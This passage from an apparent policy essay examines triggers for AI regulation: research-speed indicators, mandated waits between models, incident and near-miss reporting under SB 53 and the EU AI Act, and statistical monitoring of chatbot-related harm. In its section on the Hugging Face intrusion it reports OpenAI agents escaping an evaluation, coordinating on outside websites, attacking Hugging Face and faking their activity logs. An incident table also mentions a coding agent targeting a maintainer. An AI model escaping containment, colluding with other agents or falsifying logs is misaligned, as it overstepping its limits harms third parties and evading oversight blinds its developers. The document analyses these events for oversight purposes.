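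Scores may also jump for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models are improving especially quickly at AI research tasks, and whether the developer has suddenly increased its compute. They add that faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other risks. This is a good reason to increase monitoring, but the response should still depend on the cause. If the acceleration came from new data centres, stopping models from doing research would hardly slow it.

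The rule's main weakness is that it detects acceleration only after it has happened. Developers achieve the gain in a new model before that model can help them, so its contribution to research appears only in later models. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay in exchange for a minimum standard that every company should be willing to adopt. But three months at five times the baseline rate equals 15 months of ordinary progress, which a regulator would learn about only afterwards. A trigger needs an indicator that changes earlier to provide useful lead time.

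### More automation without a measured doubling

The share of research that AI already does is a natural candidate for a trigger. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. "Led" means Claude directed the work under human supervision. Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

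These findings are compatible. Suppose the work that Claude now leads used to take 26 percent of the researchers' time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. The team would finish the same work in 74 percent of the time, so it would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI would have to remove half of the total time to double the team's speed. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because people spend time supervising Claude and experiments still have to wait for chips.

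Measures of output can track the rate of progress even less closely. Anthropic reports that its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2025, but AI research did not become eight times as fast.

The automation index could serve as a monitoring threshold. It tracks a possible cause of acceleration, so it may rise before test scores do. A regulator could require closer reporting once the index passed an agreed level. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and other companies may define "leading" differently. An independent evaluator would have to rate at least a sample before anyone could base a restriction on the index.

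METR has since come closer to applying Anthropic's own test. According to The Straits Times, METR's November 2026 findings were that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic's threshold calls for this comparison between progress with and without AI's help, and the result is just below the threshold's factor of 2. The newspaper gives no period or margin of error. As with the biological trials that found an uplift close to 2, a small error could put the result on the other side of the threshold.

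### A waiting period before the next model

A regulator could also slow AI progress without measuring its speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers must slow down so that work on risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

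The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a government agency could extend the period considerably, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to study each model before using it to build the next.

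Amodei's fifth element links capability to safeguards. The law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could stop them from training or deploying a model that passes a set capability level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would have the agency set the levels. This option would give legal force to companies' voluntary if-then commitments, but until an agency sets the levels, nobody can say which models it would stop.

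Anthropic has begun a shorter trial of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Separately, Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller experiments continue. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay.

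The effect of a wait depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. The table assumes, generously, that all work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Waiting period | Added to a 120-day cycle | Added to a 28-day cycle | Total over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 50% | 84 days |
| 60 days | 50% | 214% | 360 days |
| 90 days | 75% | 321% | 540 days |

A fixed wait therefore has a greater relative effect as AI speeds up research, as a brake on self-improvement should. The true delay would be shorter than the wait, because employees and older models could keep working. The rule also needs a definition of "significantly more capable", or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The exception for safety work needs care too, because a better method of training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer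 and more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer of a 14-day wait inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the trial would delay the outcome by at most 84 days. His criticism is persuasive against the 14 days, which Amodei himself calls a small first step, but less so against the legal proposal, which could add 12 to 18 months.

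*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even 18 months would not be enough, and that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

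Their disagreement depends on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Lifland is right about the time needed, American companies can't delay for that long on their own. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each wait delayed progress by its full length and Chinese companies did not also wait, two waits of 90 days would use up a six-month lead, and six waits of 60 days would use up nearly all of a twelve-month lead.

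American competitors create the same problem on a smaller scale. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October. A company that waits alone falls behind, and one that has promised to wait can withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did with its earlier commitment to pause. Both are good reasons to put the waiting period into law.

A law would have its own weakness, because the regulator could both set the capability levels and lengthen the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains in the same article that Amodei offers no way to keep the regulator in check. Le Pogam also complains that rules for the largest laboratories let those companies shape the rules and shut out rivals. That complaint applies less to the waiting period, which would not burden a small company until it trained a model significantly more capable than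 its predecessors.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Later the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human abilities, becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the reason for a limit is that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, could end up beyond human control.

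At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's statement builds on an essay of 22 November in which Jakub Pachocki called for shared measures of progress and agreement on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold.

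OpenAI proposes measuring capability with *perplexity* and other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the pre-training loss that Kaplan criticised, so it has the same limitation. Pachocki concedes, according to UA.News, that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI has promised to publish its own results regularly. These could reveal a change in the company's pace, but detecting gains from reinforcement learning would require other evaluations.

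A duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real constraint if someone enforced it, so *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) is too harsh on the principle when it dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But OpenAI has not said at what perplexity the first threshold lies, how reliable monitoring has to be, what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

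## Incidents and near misses as triggers

Incidents show what models have done, whereas capability tests and progress measures show what they might do. An incident that hurt nobody but exposed a failure that could have caused great harm is a *near miss*. For example, engineers found damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights before the Challenger disaster, so the shuttle's record was worse than it looked.

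Near misses are more common than disasters, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents break out of test environments 20 times a year and one breakout in 100 causes serious harm. Serious harm then occurs about once every five years. If breakouts double to 40 a year, anyone who counts them will probably notice within the year. Someone who counts only serious harms would expect 0.4 that year and have a 67 percent chance of seeing none (e^−0.4). This reasoning holds only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. The count must also be adjusted for the number of agents in use, since twice as many agents could produce twice as many breakouts even if each agent is no more likely to break out.

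### What the laws count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" in four parts. Providers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models.

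| Law | Reportable event | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| SB 53 | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
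| EU AI Act | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | Not always |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The deception clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception.

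Under these definitions, the theft of a frontier model's weights becomes reportable only once someone is hurt, by which time the thief may have had the model for months. SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent risks of death or serious physical injury, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. A California State Senate press release on the bill made the reporting requirement sound broader. It listed weapons threats enabled by a model, major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of reportable incidents, and didn't mention injury.

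The European definition covers much smaller harms, since a single death is enough. It also covers infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A company can commit these before anyone suffers a measurable injury, so this part of the definition can sometimes serve as an early warning.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting criteria catch the events they are meant to catch. The team, mostly from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, first wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

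1. **AI causation.** Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
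5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containment require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Has a narrowly averted incident revealed a failure that affects other systems or countries?

The three outcomes are "escalate", which means countries need to coordinate; "alert", which means they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means no international response is needed. An incident escalates if it meets a condition for immediate escalation, or if harm of at least level 4 spreads across borders. A near miss leads to an alert. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would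 change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok model made sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Security researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
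| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm, with reports of hospital admissions and deaths | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
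| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used generative AI | Escalate |
| A linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

Five incidents therefore escalated, two led to alerts and three dropped out. These proportions cannot be generalized to all AI incidents, because the team chose the ten incidents to cover particular kinds of risk. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might have judged the cases differently.

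Gomez and colleagues' results depended heavily on judgement. The Grok images and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the criteria have no rule for combining scores across categories. The researchers escalated both because they judged the combined harm to be severe. An assessor who followed the written scale strictly would have issued alerts for these two cases, leaving three escalations instead of five. The espionage case met the condition for immediate escalation, although the summary of that condition does not mention cyberattacks.

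The ricin case shows that criteria whose first test is whether AI was a cause could miss a harm without precedent. If a first AI-assisted biological attack were being prepared, investigators might not know for weeks whether the suspects had used a model, and reviewers could discard the case before anyone found out. Adding a fourth outcome, under which such a case stays open until investigators have checked the suspects' AI use, would avoid this with little extra work.

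The team assessed the incidents against its own criteria, not those in SB 53 or the AI Act. It drew its conclusions about those laws from their texts as they stood in April 2026.

### Data, definitions and triggers

Gomez and colleagues explain missed incidents in terms of three layers: the data someone can observe, the definitions that settle what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, and the triggers, which depend on both. A rule about severe psychological harm can't work without a scale that describes such harm, and a regulator can't use that scale if only the developer can see the conversations. Legislators who begin with the trigger may therefore produce a rule that looks complete but that nobody can apply.

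Gomez and colleagues identify four causes of under-detection in current laws, of which the most important here is the requirement for confirmed harm. A developer may notice that a model has helped someone with a weapon, or that somebody has copied its weights, but any harm would occur later and outside the company's view. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the event and its consequences. A paper from the same project, Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warns that a rule based on confirmed harm would usually reveal such cases only after the chance to intervene had passed.

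Another cause is that the laws assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at level 2 or 3 and the whole pattern at level 4 or 5. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining related events.

Some definitions are also impractical to test. An engineer with a few days to decide can't easily establish whether a malfunction infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are much easier to apply, but they leave out a wide range of smaller harms. In one of the study's examples, a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would meet neither threshold.

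The fourth cause is that reporting rules look for separate events, so they miss continuous harms that have no clear beginning or end.

### Rules from health, finance and aviation

Other fields have dealt with several of these problems. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. Officials do not have to decide whether an outbreak is serious, because governments made that decision when they wrote the list.

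A list like this works well when the event is easy to recognise. A laboratory can identify smallpox, and a company can usually tell whether someone copied its model weights. "Loss of control" is much harder to recognise, because an agent may exceed its instructions in minor ways every day. Weight theft from a model above a dangerous-capability threshold is therefore a better candidate for an always-report list than loss of control in general.

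EU financial firms follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures of their computer systems. According to Gomez and colleagues, its numerical thresholds for a major incident include

- more than 10 percent of users or more than 100,000 clients affected,
- a duration of more than 24 hours,
- effects in at least two EU member states, and
- a financial impact above €100,000.

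Firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause. If one faulty update caused three outages, each affecting a different 40,000 clients, each outage would be below the client threshold, but the total of 120,000 would be above it. An AI rule could likewise combine breakouts that exploit the same weakness. Its thresholds would be harder to choose because AI developers have nothing comparable to banks' long records of ordinary outages.

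Aviation comes closest to a full near-miss system. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires investigators to look for the causes of near misses, so that others can avoid them, without assigning blame. This gives pilots and mechanics less reason to hide a mistake that hurt nobody. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

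The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. No deaths or injuries were reported.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was right about the three kinds of incident that require harm, since nobody was hurt and no one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion.

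It is harder to tell whether the deception clause applies. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The exception for evaluations doesn't clearly apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not trying to elicit deception. The statutory exception is narrower than Mission Local's description, which says the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation.

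It is difficult to establish whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control as dangerous conduct. But someone would still have to conclude that the agents' behaviour had made an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely, and the statute has no test for that. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. The law's compute threshold may have excluded the models involved, as McCandlish claimed.

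OpenAI reported the intrusion to the European AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The parts of the Act's definition of a reportable incident that deal with health and critical infrastructure fit the intrusion poorly. The part on property could apply if it covers damage to a company's computer systems and the damage was serious, and the part on fundamental rights could apply if the agents exposed personal data. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the Act applies at all, because they say its research exemption covers testing.

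A near-miss rule would have avoided most of these questions, because it would depend only on whether the agents had exposed a failure that could have caused serious harm. It might also have led to a warning before July. Four security researchers later found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) gives their count of 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Thousands of agents coordinating on an outside website are a clear sign that containment has failed, even if each edit is trivial.

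OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. Under a near-miss rule with SB 53's 15-day limit, a report on activity discovered on 31 May would have been due by 15 June, several weeks before the intrusion. This assumes OpenAI understood what it had found. SB 53 doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out, so a developer could argue that the 15 days begin only after it has finished investigating. A report alone would not have stopped the attack, because the Office of Emergency Services reviews reports and may pass them on, but SB 53 doesn't require any containment measures in response.

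OpenAI has since asked California to go further and have developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This is close to a near-miss test because it covers conduct that could cause a breach, even if none occurs. California would still need to add a duty to report what the monitoring finds and specify how to respond.

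### Who knows about an incident

Developers see most AI incidents first but have the least reason to report them. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". The developer sees the agent's actions but may never learn what harm followed, while a hospital or a hacked company sees the harm but may not know that a model was involved.

Reporting a near miss can bring bad publicity, an investigation and legal claims. If five companies each had ten near misses and only one company reported them, the public record would show ten incidents at the honest company and none at its rivals. A trigger based on the number of reported incidents would then restrict the honest company first. Regulators could reduce this problem by using reports to start investigations rather than restrictions, and by penalising concealment more heavily than the near miss.

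Companies may also leave incidents unreported because they read the law narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent researchers who revealed the incident said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be.

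Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki. Euractiv says it did not. ABC Color had earlier quoted a Commission spokesperson, who was discussing the wiki, as confirming an incident report from OpenAI, but he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

Regulators have some ways to find out what companies leave out. The AI Office can demand documents from model providers, and it first used this power on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Constantin relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such demands after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The AI Office also runs an anonymous channel (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) through which employees and contractors can reveal incidents that officials would not have known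 to ask about.

Some evidence lies outside every developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns used in the stress test. Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from all AI companies would not have revealed them.

The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion also shows how far outsiders depend on the company's consent. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out most of the period of activity on the German wiki. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An aviation-style investigator would need the freedom to examine both, because other developers could learn from the findings.

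### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's reporting duty began in January 2026, before the Office of Emergency Services had released its official reporting system. Early in the year, developers could find only contact details on the office's website. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

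Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, which may make companies more willing to file them but also prevents outsiders from knowing how many were filed in 2026. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low count could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies failed to report them, or that the definition excluded them. The state's response to the Hugging Face intrusion makes the last explanation plausible.

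Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limits because they base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This is a fair argument against heavy restrictions but a weak one against near-miss reporting, which is how a government would find out that a risk was real. The stronger practical concern is that officials could miss an important report among hundreds of minor ones if companies had to report every incident. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

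State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He had an interest in that conclusion as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress at the time. But others also support wider reporting. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations the governor released on 18 November include expanded incident reporting.

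*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi wrote with Scott Singer and others, appeared eight days earlier. It expects incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and says that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious ones. It lists triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, as a design choice still to be made. Wider reporting depends on how triage is designed. A developer could send a short confidential notice of each near miss. Officials could then group notices with a common cause and request a full investigation only when the pattern or the potential harm justified one.

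## Gradual change across a population as a trigger

Some harms never produce a reportable event. Chatbots might worsen the mental health of a small share of their users, or employers might slowly hire fewer beginners because AI does the work. Each case would have several possible causes, and the harm would show up only as a change in a rate. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions" and found in a stress test that current reporting rules miss them.

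A popular chatbot has users in distress every week. A trigger that fired whenever it found one would never switch off, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest *tolerance-based monitoring* instead, in which a regulator responds to an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. Banks already treat fraud this way, since they expect some losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the method would take four steps:

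1. Agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies measure the same thing.
2. Collect data continuously. The figures that companies have published so far are snapshots from research projects.
3. Establish a baseline from enough data to separate a trend from ordinary variation, probably by pooling several developers' records.
4. Decide what counts as abnormal, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise over a set period or a rate above a fixed ceiling.

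The ceiling matters because a baseline can already include harm. If chatbots had doubled the rate of some disorder among their users before anyone started counting, the doubled rate would look normal. A regulator could discover this only by comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

### Psychological harm from chatbots

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress among people who use ChatGPT in a given week.

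| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would overstate the total. The first two groups together make up between 0.15 and 0.22 percent of users, depending on how much they overlap.

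Gomez and colleagues merge these categories when they give 0.07 percent, or about 500,000 people, as the share with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". OpenAI's 0.07 percent covers only psychosis and mania. With the same number of users, the merged category would include roughly 1.1 to 1.6 million people. If a regulator used 0.07 percent as its baseline, the rate would appear to double or triple when the count was corrected.

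Comparing companies is harder still. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations that measured "disempowerment potential", which overlaps with OpenAI's categories but does not match them. The two companies' figures therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT or Claude carries the greater risk. The Anthropic study found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

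OpenAI's percentages also measure signs of distress, which people may have had before they opened the chatbot. The model's responses are closer to the harm a regulator would want to prevent. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. The share of users in distress could therefore stay the same while the danger to them fell considerably, so a monitoring scheme should track both the distress and the responses. Judging responses is inexact, though. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

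### Separating a real rise from noise

Suppose an auditor runs software that looks for signs of distress, called a classifier, on a random sample of one million users each week, and it flags 700 of them on average, or 0.07 percent. Chance alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.0007 × 0.9993), or about 26. Around 95 percent of weekly counts would therefore fall between 648 and 752 even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

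A small change in the classifier can move the count further than that. Suppose 500 of the million users belong in the category, and the classifier catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else, or about 300 people, for a count of about 700. If an update raises the rate of wrong flags to 0.04 percent, the count rises to about 800, almost four standard deviations above normal, although no user's condition has changed. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

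Changes to the product can also shift the trend. A new model might encourage people to talk about their problems, or a new feature might attract younger users. Before switching classifiers, a developer could run the old and new versions on the same conversations for several weeks and recalculate the baseline. This would remove the effect of the classifier change from the trend, but not the effects of product changes.

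Factories have long used *control charts* to decide when a change is large enough to investigate. The chart has a limit on either side of the baseline, usually three standard deviations away. In this example, the limits are 621 and 779. If the counts varied only by chance, about one week in 370 would fall outside them.

A control chart works well for sudden jumps but can take a long time to reveal a small, lasting rise. A *cumulative-sum rule* is better at this because it carries each week's excess forward:

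new sum = max(0, old sum + count − baseline − allowance)

The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum, and is usually half the smallest rise worth detecting. The rule fires when the sum passes a limit, often four or five standard deviations. With an allowance of 13 and a limit of 132, a count that settles at 740 adds 27 a week to the sum, which reaches 135 in the fifth week. The control chart would have only about a 7 percent chance of firing in any one of those weeks.

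Both rules become too sensitive if a developer applies them to all its users. Among 700 million people, 0.07 percent is 490,000, and chance moves that number by only about 700, or 0.14 percent. A school holiday could therefore push the rate past a limit based on sampling error alone. The regulator should instead base the limits on how much the rate has varied in practice and how large a rise would justify a response. That choice also sets the balance between false alarms and missed warnings.

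### Signals from drug safety

Medicines regulators look for side effects in voluntary reports from doctors and patients, often without knowing how many people took each drug. They look for *disproportionality*, which means that a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The *proportional reporting ratio* divides that share by the corresponding share for all other drugs. Under a common set of cut-offs, a combination of drug and side effect becomes a signal if

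- the ratio is at least 2,
- there are at least three cases, and
- the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is at least 4.

Another common method uses a similar ratio based on odds and requires the lower end of its 95 percent interval to be above 1.

Suppose health services received 1,000 reports about one chatbot, 40 of them mentioning psychosis, and 20,000 reports about other software, 200 of them mentioning psychosis. The shares are 4 percent and 1 percent, a ratio of 4. The chi-squared statistic is about 76, so this would clearly be a signal.

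A signal would not show that the chatbot caused the psychosis. After a widely publicised death, for example, doctors may report similar cases more often for that product. A signal is therefore a reason for experts to review the cases. Comparing one chatbot with the others could also miss a harm that they all cause equally, because the ratio would be near 1. The method's main advantage for AI is that the reports come from people who see the outcome, so the regulator does not have to rely on the developer's classifier.

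### Unemployment triggers and slow change

Labour markets have long public records and several established triggers. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) determines when recessions began, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* notes that the committee sometimes does so only after the recession has ended. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm created a faster indicator, the Sahm rule. It fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the past year.

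Fortune (2024) put the Sahm rule reading at 0.43 points in late July 2024. The next monthly figures raised it to 0.53, the difference between an average of 4.13 percent and a low of 3.60 percent. DataSetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the NBER had not declared a recession for 2024 or 2025.

Sahm had warned before the crossing that the rule was probably overstating the weakness, because immigration and the pandemic had changed the supply of workers. Unemployment can rise because employers need fewer people or because more people are looking for work. If 5.76 million people in a labour force of 160 million are unemployed, the rate is 3.6 percent. If another million people start looking for work and haven't yet found it, the rate rises to 4.2 percent, enough to trigger the rule once the average catches up, although nobody has lost a job. After the crossing, Sahm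 explained that her rule does not separate these causes, according to a second Fortune article (2024).

The rule has the opposite weakness when AI's effect is slow. It compares unemployment only with the past year, so it misses any steady rise of less than 0.5 points a year. Unemployment could rise by 0.4 points a year for a decade, 4 points in total, without triggering the rule.

The US Extended Benefits programme, which adds weeks of unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high, has a similar problem. Its basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming regular benefits. That rate's 13-week average must be at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. Suppose the rate rises by 10 percent a year, from 5 to 5.5 to 6.05 percent. The last figure is only 115 percent of the average of the first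 two, so the basic trigger does not fire.

States can adopt further triggers. One fires at an insured rate of 6 percent without the comparison. Another fires when the total unemployment rate averages at least 6.5 percent over three months and is at least 110 percent of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. Because states choose whether to adopt these triggers, workers with the same needs can receive different help depending on where they live. In its June *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) criticises the Extended Benefits triggers as late and uneven, and notes that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. But firing earlier also has a drawback, because the extra weeks then begin while jobs are still fairly easy to find.

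A graduate who cannot find a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance and so is not counted in the insured unemployment rate. In January 2026 Sahm told Fortune (2026) that she worried about very low hiring without layoffs, because policymakers who watch only for the usual signs of a downturn may ignore the people looking for work. The evidence on AI and young workers suggests this pattern of low hiring without layoffs.

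### The dispute over young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in the data to July 2025.

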